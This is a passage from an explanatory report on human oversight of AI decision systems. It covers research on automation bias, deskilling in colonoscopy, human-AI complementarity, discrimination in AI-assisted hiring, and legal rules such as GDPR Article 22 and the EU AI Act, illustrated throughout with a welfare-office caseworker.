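The same review describes a smaller experiment that did include unaided reading. Ten professional breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without an AI that marked suspicious areas. In cases where the AI had missed a cancer, their median detection rate was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. The AI's error in these cases was an absence of marks, not a wrong answer that the readers could have followed.

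Experts did better in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, in which nine readers looked for bulging arteries in brain scans. On scans that the AI had wrongly marked, inexperienced readers gave the lowest rating of suspicion in 63% of readings without the AI and 23% with it. For very experienced readers, the figure was 63% both times. Each group made only 30 such readings, which is too few to show that experts are immune. But when the AI marks a healthy artery, an expert can look at that spot and recognise it as harmless, whereas when the AI misses a cancer, even an expert has no reason to look again.

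Experts may also notice things that an AI overlooks. LUMS, a university in Lahore, reports a randomised trial in which 58 Pakistani physicians worked through diagnostic cases. Those who could use the language model GPT-4o scored 71% on average, compared with 43% for those who had conventional online resources. The model alone outscored the physicians who used it, but in 31% of cases the physicians did better. According to Ihsan Ayyub Qazi, who led the study, these cases involved warning signs and contextual details that the model seems to have missed. The researchers could identify these cases from the scores, but a physician treating a patient has no scores and must guess whether the case is one of them.

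### What a course on AI can do

All 58 physicians had completed 20 hours of training in using AI tools, including how to recognise the tools' mistakes. LUMS concludes that such training is essential, but the trial did not test this, because both groups had taken the course. It shows only how much GPT-4o helped physicians who were already trained.

A second trial by the same researchers tested how trained physicians respond to bad advice. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) sets out the plan, and *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the results. The 44 participants had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write instructions for them and how to evaluate their output critically. They then had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations. Half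 of them received the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the cases. About 70% of participants chose to consult the model, according to NEJM Clinician.

Physicians given unaltered advice scored 84.9% for their diagnostic reasoning, and those given altered advice scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 points, with a margin of error of about 6 points. These averages cover all six cases, but the altered advice contained errors in only three. If those errors did not lower scores in the other three cases, the loss in the cases with errors was about 28 points.

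Twenty hours of training did not make these physicians safe from wrong advice, but it may have helped. *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the trial had no untrained group, so nobody knows whether untrained physicians would have lost more than 14 points.

A little knowledge of AI might make people rely on it too much. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, in some cases with advice from a human or an AI. People with the least knowledge and experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust its advice. Those with somewhat more tended to over-rely on it, and this tendency levelled off among the most knowledgeable. The study measured knowledge rather than assigning it, so other differences between participants could explain the pattern. The participants were also members of the public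 with no training in identifying aircraft. Still, an office that gives its staff an hour's introduction to AI should check whether they become better at finding errors, because the training might only make them more comfortable with the software.

Information about the specific case may help overseers in ways that general training cannot. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial with 72 physicians who had already had AI training. They worked through six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained serious errors that the researchers had inserted. Half of the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a green, amber or red light. The researchers calculated this rating by averaging the judgements of three language models from different families.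 Physicians who saw the display scored 7.6 points higher than those who did not, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9 points.

The trial tested both kinds of information together, so it cannot show which one helped. The lights may also work less well outside the experiment. Other models can often spot an error that researchers inserted into one model's answer, but they may share a mistake that the model made by itself.

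### Practice on the system's mistakes

Instead of taking a general course on the fact that AI systems make mistakes, the caseworker could practise on the mistakes of the system he uses. He would get old files with the system's recommendations, some of them wrong, decide each file, and then learn what he had missed. After a few files in which the claimant had just lost a job, he would probably start to check the date of the wage record.

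Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) tested whether people check an automated aid more thoroughly after seeing it fail in training, in *Misuse of automated decision aids*. Their 24 participants supervised a spacecraft's simulated life-support system, using an aid that diagnosed faults and recommended repairs. Before a repair, participants could look up the readings needed to confirm the diagnosis. During training, some participants experienced a few wrong diagnoses, while the others only learned that the aid might fail. Those who had seen it fail went on to check more of the relevant readings, but still not all the ones they needed. Participants who followed a wrong diagnosis in the final test tended to be those who had checked the least.

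The experiment suggests that people are more likely to check after seeing real failures than after only being warned about them. It was too small to establish how many wrong decisions this prevents, and it doesn't show how long the effect lasts. The duration matters for a caseworker who may see few errors in the year after training.

Dratsch told RSNA, the radiology society that published his experiment, that teaching users how a system reasons could reduce automation bias, as could showing the probability of each output and making users feel accountable for their decisions. A caseworker could learn the reasoning of a rule-based tool such as Avola fairly completely. But even a language model's developers can only partly explain how it reaches a particular answer, so a list of its documented failures would probably be more useful.

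The office should update the list by repeating the exercise with new errors after every substantial change to the software. A caseworker who has learned to distrust the system on recent job losses will override good recommendations if the supplier repairs the data link and nobody tells him.

### Bainbridge's argument

Practice on a system's errors assumes that the overseer already knows the subject. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation gradually erodes this knowledge. She was writing about industrial plants and aircraft, where designers had automated the routine work and left operators to monitor the machines and take over in an emergency.

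Bainbridge argued that people learn to control a process by doing it and seeing the results, and that they recall what they know more easily if they use it often. An operator who only watches gets neither kind of practice. When the automation fails, however, the process is probably behaving in an unusual way, so the operator needs more skill than ordinary work would require. She pointed out that the first people to monitor an automated plant can rely on what they learned when they ran it by hand, but their successors will never have done so. She concluded that the most reliable systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get the least practice.

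In the welfare office, the caseworker who spots the out-of-date wage has probably decided hundreds of claims himself. A colleague who joins after the office adopts the system might spend her first year approving its recommendations. She could know every rule and still not find it odd that someone applying for income support has a steady wage on record.

The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026), an opinion article, applies much the same argument to office work. It asks when a lawyer who has spent two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts will lose the ability to notice what a draft leaves out. It also claims that many of today's overseers could no longer do the work without AI, but gives no measurements of how they perform without it.

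The comparison with office work is imperfect, because a pilot has to take over the controls within seconds, while a caseworker who has forgotten a rule can look it up. An overseer who reviews files carefully is also still practising part of the job, so Bainbridge's argument applies best to one who approves files without reading them.

### Detection rates in colonoscopy

The best-known test of loss of skill, or *deskilling*, comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera. The doctor looks for and removes adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. The share of examinations in which a doctor finds at least one is a standard measure of quality, because patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

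Late in 2021, four Polish centres introduced an AI that marks suspected growths on the screen during colonoscopies. After that, the date of an examination determined whether the AI was on or off. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations done without AI in roughly the three months before and after its introduction. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

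Before the doctors started using the AI, they found an adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations. Afterwards, they found one in 22.4% of the 648 examinations they did without it. The drop of 6 percentage points has a margin of error of about 4.5 points, and it remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex.

Other changes could explain some or all of the drop. At the start of 2022 Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the comparison rose from 795 to 1,382, including those with AI. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas for reasons the adjustment missed. The drop was also largest at the two centres that started with the highest rates. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that an unusually good run before the centres began using AI could account for this.

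The examinations with AI give another reason for caution. Randomised trials have found that AI raises the detection rate by about 8 points on average. Yet in the Polish centres, the rate with AI was 25.3%, lower than the 28.4% the doctors had achieved without it a few months earlier. If the only change had been a loss of unaided skill, the AI should have made up for it. The low rate suggests that something else had changed too, perhaps the patients, although the difference could be due to chance. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that the trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI, because the doctors who worked without it in those trials had already become worse through using it on other days.

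Even if the AI caused the drop, the doctors may not have lost any ability. Budzyń and colleagues think that people who get used to such support may become "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" without it. A doctor used to seeing marks on the screen may look less carefully when working without the AI. That seems more likely than doctors with an average of 27 years in the profession losing a skill within three months.

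Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, looked for a lasting loss of skill. They followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before the doctors had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The researchers measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

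| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after the AI was removed than before it was introduced. The inexperienced doctors found more while they had the AI, but almost all of that gain disappeared after adjustment for differences between their patients. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the drop seen in Poland may be temporary, occurring while doctors alternate between working with and without AI and fading once the AI is gone.

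This result is reassuring but does not rule out some loss. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%. The AI also made no measurable difference to these doctors while they used it, so it may have taken over little of their work, in which case Bainbridge's argument would predict little loss. The inexperienced doctors had about two years between their first recorded examination and the final phase, and they might have improved more in that time without the AI. Comparing them with their own starting point cannot show whether they would have.

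Pedersen and colleagues also describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which doctors' detection rates without AI did not decline after AI was introduced. Doctors who already found many adenomas kept improving, while those who found few did not. However, doctors may improve over three years for reasons unrelated to the AI, which could hide a loss of skill.

Together, these studies suggest that a quick and permanent loss of skill is unlikely among experienced doctors. They provide little evidence about people who learned the job with the AI already in place or who almost never work without it. They also measure how well doctors find growths unaided, not how well they notice the AI's mistakes. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both the Polish and the Norwegian study, told Scientific American that the loss of skill needs more research and has no established remedy yet.

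### Unaided work and planted errors

Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the process by hand for a short time in each shift or, where that was impossible, having them practise on a simulator. *The oversight paradox* likewise recommends regular practice without the system, just as pilots practise flying without the autopilot. A welfare office could have each caseworker decide one file in ten without seeing the system's recommendation.

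How much extra time this practice takes depends on how thoroughly caseworkers already check files. If they spend 20 minutes checking each of 21 files a day, deciding two of them unaided will take little extra time. If they approve most of 60 files a day unread, they need the practice more, but deciding six unaided will take 2 of their 7 hours.

The office can protect claimants from a caseworker's rusty judgement by showing him the system's recommendation after he has recorded his decision but before the letter goes out, so that he can look again at any file where the two differ. This is the cognitive forcing described earlier, and it also gives him feedback. Unaided practice may need feedback to be useful. The Polish doctors were already doing nearly half of their examinations without AI, and their detection rate still fell. If the AI was responsible, unaided work alone was not enough to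 preserve their skill. Doctors usually do not find out when they overlook a growth, so those examinations gave them little chance to learn from their misses.

For new staff, working without AI first matters more than the share of cases they decide without it. An office could have them decide claims unaided for their first few months, with a senior colleague reviewing the results, before giving them the AI system. The office would lose some of the time the software was meant to save, and nobody has tested how many months are enough.

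Planted errors provide the other kind of practice. At airports, software inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags and then tells baggage screeners whether they noticed them. Suppose the welfare system is wrong in 1% of files. A caseworker who checks 21 files a day will get about one file with an error a week. If the office adds one file with a planted error each day, he will get about six a week, and he can learn the same day which planted errors he missed. The office must keep the planted files from reaching claimants.

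Planting errors more often may also make the caseworker too suspicious, so the office should count the sound recommendations he reverses as well as the planted errors he catches. The office can plant only the kinds of error it knows about. For example, it could not have planted an out-of-date wage before someone discovered that the records lagged. A caseworker who catches every planted error may therefore still miss a new kind, and whether he does depends on how well he knows the subject.

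An office can test knowledge of the subject separately. *Augmentation or erosion?* proposes auditing how well clinicians perform without AI, but notes that the value of such audits is unproven. In an office with ten caseworkers, each could decide 20 closed files a year without the system, and a panel could determine the right answers. This would take the caseworkers about 67 hours in total, plus the panel's time. If the group's unaided accuracy fell from 85% one year to 70% the next, the 15-point drop would be well outside the margin of error of about 8 points. Twenty files would be too few to judge any one caseworker, which may make staff more willing to take the test.

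## Whether decisions improve when people override the AI

An office that tests its caseworkers without the system can compare how often the caseworkers are right alone, how often the system is right alone, and how often the two are right together. Suppose these figures are 75%, 90% and 85%. A supplier would cite the 10-point improvement over caseworkers working alone, while a manager who wants to cut staff would point out that the system is 5 points more accurate without them.

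Researchers call the first result *augmentation*, meaning that a person with AI does better than the person alone. *Synergy* means that the combination does better than both the person alone and the AI alone. Official guidance from the EDPS (2025) sets a test closer to synergy, defining meaningful oversight as active involvement that improves the quality of the system's decisions. The caseworkers in this example fail that test because, although they decide better than they used to, they don't improve on the system's decisions.

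### Augmentation without synergy

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. In over 95% of the combinations, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, as an overseer does. To compare experiments with different scoring systems, they used Hedges' $g$, which is roughly

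$$g=\frac{\text{average score with AI}-\text{average score of the baseline}}{\text{standard deviation of the scores}}$$

If scores on a test have a standard deviation of 10 points, a $g$ of 0.5 is a gain of 5 points.

The same researchers have since built a system of AI agents that finds new experiments, extracts their results and updates the analysis. The October 2026 edition (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026, in *AutoAnalysis*) covers 420 papers, all on generative AI.

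| Person with AI, compared with | Experiments from 2020–23 | Experiments on generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| The person alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| The person alone or the AI alone, whichever did better | −0.23 | −0.35 |

On average, AI helped people, but the combination did worse than the better of the two would have done alone. The results differed greatly by type of task. In the earlier experiments, combinations did worse than the better of the two when people chose from a fixed set of options (−0.27). They seemed to do better when people created something, such as a text or an image (+0.19), although that gain could be due to chance. Most of the decisions that institutions ask overseers to approve involve choosing from a fixed set of options.

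Whether people or the AI were better at the task to begin with mattered even more. When people alone outperformed the AI, the combination did better than either (+0.46), but when the AI outperformed people, the combination did worse than the AI alone (−0.54). One experiment in the analysis used the same procedure for different tasks, with an AI that was equally accurate at each.

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
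|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves. This is a problem for oversight, because institutions mostly buy AI systems for tasks they expect the systems to do better than their staff can.

The loss relative to AI alone is less certain than the gain. Recchia and colleagues point out that the 2024 analysis found no overall effect among the experiments from 2022–23 alone. The figure of −0.35 for generative AI comes from only 54 experiments, because most studies didn't test the AI alone, and it shrinks to −0.20 without the eight most unusual ones. Software also did nearly all of the reviewing. The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage themselves, though a second AI agent from another developer found no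 wrong figures in the 30 papers whose data it checked. The analysis includes only peer-reviewed experiments, so many probably used models that developers have since replaced.

The baseline is also demanding because researchers determine whether people or the AI did better after seeing the results, whereas an office may not know whether its staff or its software will do better on next month's claims.

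### Why two good judges can combine badly

People and AI systems often make different mistakes, so in principle they could gain a lot by working together. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), groups of three people were right on 62.5% of items and an AI model on 65.3%. Someone who always knew which of the two to believe would have scored over ten percentage points higher than either. The model also shared fewer errors with the people than with a second AI model, so a human second opinion added more new information than another AI's.

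Nobody knows in advance whether the AI's answer or a person's is right, and practical methods of choosing between them recovered little of the possible gain in accuracy. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) handed a question to people whenever the AI's confidence was low. The AI alone was right 68.9% of the time. On another 8.9% of questions the AI was wrong and people were right, so a perfect method of choosing would have reached 77.8%. The actual method reached 69.3%, because the AI was about as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones.

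In one experiment, people saw the two answers the AI rated most likely on questions where its confidence was low. Their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the AI's own 37.7%. This meets the usual definition of synergy, but the gain came mainly from people adopting the AI's correct suggestions and hardly at all from catching its errors.

Another obstacle arises when the person and the AI rely on the same evidence. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) analyses people who treat an AI's recommendation as independent of what they already know when it is partly based on the same facts. Suppose the caseworker starts with even odds that a claimant is ineligible, and an old wage record makes ineligibility four times as likely. He should now estimate the probability of ineligibility at 80%. The system then recommends refusal based on the same record. If he counts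 the recommendation as new evidence, he multiplies the odds by four again and reaches 94%.

The claimant then brings a letter from her employer confirming that she lost her job, which multiplies the odds that she is eligible by eight. If the caseworker has counted the wage record once, the odds of ineligibility are now 4 to 8, a probability of 33%, and he pays her. If he has counted it twice, the odds are 16 to 8, a probability of 67%, and he refuses. Without the AI, he would have decided correctly. The paper shows that a weak AI can harm decisions in this way, so an office does better to withhold the AI's advice until the AI improves.

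### A fair AI and a discriminatory one

Institutions hope overseers will prevent discrimination as well as protect accuracy. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether they do prevent it, in the largest experiment on the question with professionals. In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025) asked 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany to choose whom to hire or lend to.

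The applicants were 528 real Italians and Germans. In February 2023, they had spent five minutes adding up sets of four numbers, which measured how well they would do a job. They had also received a small loan that tripled in value and had decided how much to pay back. The researchers used these results to train two kinds of AI. The "generic" AI used each applicant's age, education, income, interview score, gender and nationality, while the "fair" AI left out gender and nationality.

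Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants and picked one from each pair. About a third had no help, a third had the fair AI's grades and a third had the generic AI's. The researchers told the professionals which AI's grades they had, and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it could lead them to discriminate. They paid the professionals according to how a chosen applicant had performed.

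Participants followed the generic AI as readily as the fair one, so the warning did not make them noticeably more careful. An earlier conference paper on the same experiment, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024), gives the detailed results. Without AI, participants favoured women over men and Germans over Italians. With the fair AI, the gender bias disappeared but the nationality bias remained. With the generic AI, which strongly favoured men and slightly favoured Germans, participants discriminated against women and Italians.

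The final report emphasises that participants followed both AI systems equally, while the conference paper concludes that they showed *algorithm aversion*, a reluctance to take an algorithm's advice. Both can be true, because participants followed the two systems equally but not often. Even when the AI graded one applicant two steps above the other, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The generic AI's advice still reversed the direction of the gender bias.

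Frequent overriding did not make participants' choices fairer, because they overrode the AI partly to suit their own preferences. Those preferences influenced their choices about as much with either AI as without one. Most participants would have earned significantly more by always following either AI, though the experiment probably exaggerates this advantage because the researchers trained the AIs on the same pool of applicants and set none aside for a final test.

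The fair AI was also less accurate than the generic one in the researchers' checks (about 85% versus 92%). An employer who judged overseers only by applicants' later performance might therefore reward them for following the generic AI, even though it discriminated. In interviews with 13 participants, people said they would put their company's interests ahead of their own views on fairness, and asked for clearer guidance on when to override. An overseer with those priorities is unlikely to stop discrimination that seems to benefit the employer.

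### Managers, judges and recruiters at work

Participants in an experiment have little information beyond what the researchers show them. A manager who interviews a job applicant may notice something that no test measures, so overseers in field studies have a better chance of improving decisions by overriding the AI.

In *Discretion in Hiring* (2018), Hoffman, Kahn and Li studied 15 firms that introduced a computerised test for low-skilled service jobs. The test rated applicants green, yellow or red, and managers could still hire whom they liked. Workers stayed in their jobs about 15% longer after the firms introduced the test. But managers who more often hired a yellow applicant while a green one was available hired workers who left sooner. Green applicants whom managers first passed over and later hired also tended to stay longer than the yellow applicants hired ahead of them. Managers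 might have been looking for qualities other than how long applicants would stay, but the researchers found no sign that the workers hired as exceptions were more productive.

Some overseers can improve on an AI's decisions even when overrides make decisions worse on average. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) examined American judges who overrode an algorithm's bail recommendations. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of these did no better than if they had picked cases at random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm. They seemed to make more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked, and to react less to dramatic recent events. A court that abolished overrides would prevent the other judges' mistakes but would also lose the corrections these judges make.

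Recruiters at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, provide the most favourable evidence, although it concerns gender balance and not accuracy. For each vacancy, an AI recommends 100 candidates from a database of over 180,000 CVs. Recruiters can check this list before searching the database themselves, or skip it. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, analysed 58,765 vacancies from April 2023 to July 2025 using the ratio

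$$\frac{\text{share of women in the database whom recruiters contacted}}{\text{share of men in the database whom recruiters contacted}}$$

A ratio of 1 means women and men were equally likely to hear from a recruiter. The ratio for the AI alone assumes that recruiters would have contacted the AI's top candidates without looking at anyone else.

| Who chose the candidates | Ratio |
|---|---|
| The AI alone | 0.70 |
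| Recruiters who skipped the AI's list | 0.81 |
| Recruiters who checked the list, all candidates | 0.85 |
| Their choices from the AI's list | 0.79 |
| Their choices from their own later searches | 0.88 |

Recruiters who worked from the AI's list contacted a group that was more balanced than the AI's top candidates, even though the portal hid candidates' names, photographs and gender. They then found a still more balanced group through their own searches. Kaya and Bogers think the AI may have learned an old bias from the years when recruiters could see names and photographs.

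The advantage of combining the two is much less certain. Recruiters chose when to check the list, often based on the industry and how hard the vacancy was to fill. The ratio also compares the people contacted with everyone in the database, not with those qualified for the job. If recruiters tended to skip the list for electricians and check it for nurses, the ratios would differ even if the AI had no influence. The paper reports a significant gap of 0.063 between recruiters who used the list and those who did not, but the averages in the table differ by only about 0.04. The 0.063 figure matches only the recruiters' later searches.

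The portal has no record of whom employers eventually hire, so these data cannot show whether the more balanced lists contained better candidates. Candidates' replies provide a partial check. Lists with more women had a very slightly higher share of interested candidates, so the recruiters do not seem to have made their lists more balanced by contacting people who did not want the jobs.

### When a right to adjust makes people use the system

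Even an overseer who lowers accuracy might be worth having if staff would otherwise refuse to use the system. Sele and Chugunova tested this with 292 students at ETH Zurich, a technical university, and summarise their results in Oxford Law Blogs' *Putting a Human in the Loop*. The students used short personal profiles to predict how other people had done in a mathematics test. They could get an estimate from a statistical model or another person, and knew that both were equally accurate on average.

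Students chose the model 66% of the time when they had to accept its estimates unchanged, and 7 percentage points more often when they could adjust them. Being able to adjust the estimates also made students more confident in their predictions, but their adjustments made those predictions less accurate. They were less likely to adjust estimates that were badly wrong than ones that were slightly wrong, and when they did adjust the badly wrong ones, they tended to make smaller changes.

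Whether people's greater willingness to use a system they can adjust makes up for the accuracy lost to their adjustments depends on the size of each effect. Suppose caseworkers are right 75% of the time alone, the system is right 90% of the time, and caseworkers who adjust its advice are right 87% of the time. If they consult a system they can't adjust on 60% of files, their overall accuracy is 84%. If they consult one they can adjust on 80% of files, it is 84.6%, so the right to adjust would barely improve accuracy. In the experiment, however, the alternative to the model was another person's equally good estimate, so the extra 7 points do not show how many people would otherwise have worked with no advice. An office that can require its staff to consult the system also has less need to persuade them to use it.

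### What accuracy leaves out

Defenders of human judgement can reply that most of these studies score people against a recorded outcome, such as how long a worker stayed or whether a defendant reoffended. An overseer with a different goal will look inaccurate by that measure.

Virginia gave judges a score predicting whether a defendant would reoffend, to help them decide whom to spare from prison. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) found that judges took the scores into account but often departed from them for young defendants. The algorithm rated young people as high-risk because they reoffend more, whereas the judges treated youth as a reason for leniency. Overall, the scores did not detectably improve public safety or reduce imprisonment. In simulations, following the recommendations strictly had some benefits but would have sent substantially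 more young people to prison. Whether the judges' departures were mistakes depends on what sentences are for, which cannot be determined from reoffending rates.

The recorded outcome may be unfair. If a hiring system learns from managers' past ratings and those managers marked women down, a recruiter who corrects for this will disagree with the ratings and be scored as less accurate. The problem can remain even when the outcome genuinely measures performance, as with the generic AI in the Joint Research Centre's experiment. Gender and nationality seemed to improve its predictions, but an employer may have no right to use them.

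Many outcomes are also never observed. A court learns whether a defendant it released went on to offend, but not whether a defendant it kept in jail would have done so. The benefits office has the same problem. Suppose the system proposes to refuse 100 claims, 60 of them from eligible claimants, and a caseworker pays them all. He makes 40 mistakes, compared with 60 if he had refused everyone. But auditors may later find all 40 overpayments, while only 15 of the 60 eligible claimants would have won an appeal against refusal. The office's records would then show 40 errors, compared with 15 if he had accepted the refusals, and his overrides would appear to have made decisions worse.

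Angelova and colleagues accounted for this problem by comparing judges who were assigned similar cases roughly at random, and most judges' overrides still did badly. Better measurement therefore doesn't always make overrides look better. In the welfare office, the independent rechecks suggested earlier would give a fairer comparison than appeals and audits do.

A third kind of reply concerns how an institution treats people, whatever it decides. A claimant may accept a refusal more easily after someone has heard her out, and one who supports a dying relative may need an exception. These are good reasons to have a person decide, but only if that person listens and has the power to make exceptions. A caseworker who approves a refusal without reading it does not make the decision more accurate or give the claimant a hearing.

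Exceptions made out of mercy can also be unfair. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment preferred applicants from their own country when asked, and officials with the same preference could easily show more understanding towards their compatriots. If the office asks caseworkers to record each exception and the reason for it, it can check whether similar claimants get similar treatment. When the same exception recurs, legislators can write it into the rules so that it no longer depends on which caseworker handles the claim.

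### Overrides based on new information

Overriding is most justified when the overseer has relevant information that the system lacks. The successful bail judges apparently did, and so did the child-welfare staff who departed from faulty risk scores after hearing the caller's account. A person who has only the system's data, and is worse than the system at interpreting them, will usually make the decision worse by overriding it.

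An office could therefore split the work between people and software instead of having a person repeat all of it. The system might compare wages with the legal limit while the caseworker finds out whether the claimant still has the job. Vaccaro and colleagues found that experiments with some division of labour had better results on both tests, although they may have differed from the rest in other ways. Only three of the 106 earlier experiments had assigned separate tasks in advance, and their average gain of 0.22 could easily be due to chance.

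Offices could learn which overrides to encourage by recording the reason for each one and having a second team check the results.

| Reason for the override | Overrides | Right | Wrong | Net effect on correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A document or fact the system did not have | 40 | 36 | 4 | +32 |
| A different impression of the same data | 60 | 20 | 40 | −20 |

Together, the overrides produce 12 more correct decisions than the system alone. If the office allowed only the first kind of override, it would gain 32 correct decisions. It would have to judge exceptions made out of mercy separately, because the caseworker may agree with the system about every fact and still have a good reason to pay.

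## What the law requires of human reviewers, and who is held responsible

In the European Union, an office that forbids reviewers to override an automated system could make its refusals of income support unlawful, even if its records show that most overrides were mistakes. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way, as such a refusal does. An organisation may make these decisions only if a contract with the person makes them necessary, a law authorises them, or the person has explicitly consented. If it relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their side of the case and contest the outcome.

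If a person reviews a decision before it is final, the decision can fall outside Article 22, which gives organisations an incentive to add a token sign-off. Europe's data protection authorities tried to prevent this in guidelines they finalised in February 2018. Under these guidelines, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data.

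### The SCHUFA ruling

In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case in which a bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA told the applicant the score and roughly how it was calculated, but kept the weight of each factor secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to refusal in almost all cases. Under SCHUFA's interpretation, nobody would have owed the applicant a full explanation, because the bank did not know the details of the calculation and SCHUFA had not made the decision.

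The ruling comes close to a test of real authority, because it depends on how far the score settles the outcome. But the Court set no percentage above which a lender draws "strongly" on a score. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) reads the ruling as being about a lender whose reviewer considered nothing except the score. The judgment rests on the score's effect, not on what any employee read. If a lender's staff read every file and still agree with an accurate system 99% of the time, they make the decisions on the paper's reading, but on a stricter reading the score might still be the decision.

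In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 of the GDPR to make it easier to justify automated decisions as necessary for a contract. The digital rights network EDRi warned in *GDPR position Omnibus* (2026) that this could reduce human intervention to a formality. The member states' first compromise text dropped the change, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* does not list Article 22 among the GDPR changes, but it is a short news report and cannot settle the matter. The European Parliament has yet to adopt its position, and its lead negotiators want committee votes before February 2027, according to Lider's *Kraj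 cookie bannera?*. The existing Article 22 applies until the Parliament and the member states agree on a law.

### Suppliers' and users' duties under the AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system, usually the company that developed it, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, notice anomalies, remain aware of automation bias, interpret, disregard or reverse its output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the deployer, such as a benefits office that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

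These duties would give a caseworker causal power and some epistemic access, two of the four conditions that Sterz and colleagues set for effective oversight. "Support" could include enough time to read a file, but the Act doesn't set a minimum time or a share of errors that overseers must catch.

Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025), in *Better together?*, criticise how the Act divides oversight duties between providers and deployers. They also find that it lacks provisions on oversight by the organisation as a whole and on how long oversight should last. For example, a provider could supply a good override button without knowing that the office using it allows three minutes per file. The office could appoint well-trained staff, but the provider might not tell them that a recent update made errors more common after job losses.

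The duties in Articles 14 and 26 do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the EU adopted a law on 29 June that postponed them (Society for Computers & Law, *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*). *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (*The National Law Review*, 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date covers uses such as benefits, hiring and credit, and the later one covers AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. For now, a European caseworker's approval mainly has to satisfy the GDPR.

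A broader duty to train staff has applied since February 2025, when Article 4 of the original Act began requiring providers and deployers to do their best to ensure that staff had sufficient "AI literacy", meaning the knowledge to use AI systems in an informed way. The Commission proposed replacing this with a duty on itself and the member states to encourage such training. Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* reports that the compromise confirmed in May 2026 also amended the literacy rules, so employers should no longer rely on the 2024 wording. Article 26 separately requires training for overseers. The trials of trained physicians showed that training does not guarantee that someone will reject wrong advice.

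### Rules in California, Britain and the Pentagon

California has one of the most concrete definitions of human involvement. Its privacy agency's regulations took effect in January 2026, and businesses that already use automated technology for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply. The rules cover decisions about loans, housing, education, jobs and health care, but not decisions by public welfare offices. A human is involved only if the person making the decision

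- knows how to interpret and use the technology's output,
- reviews and analyses that output and any other relevant information, and
- has the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

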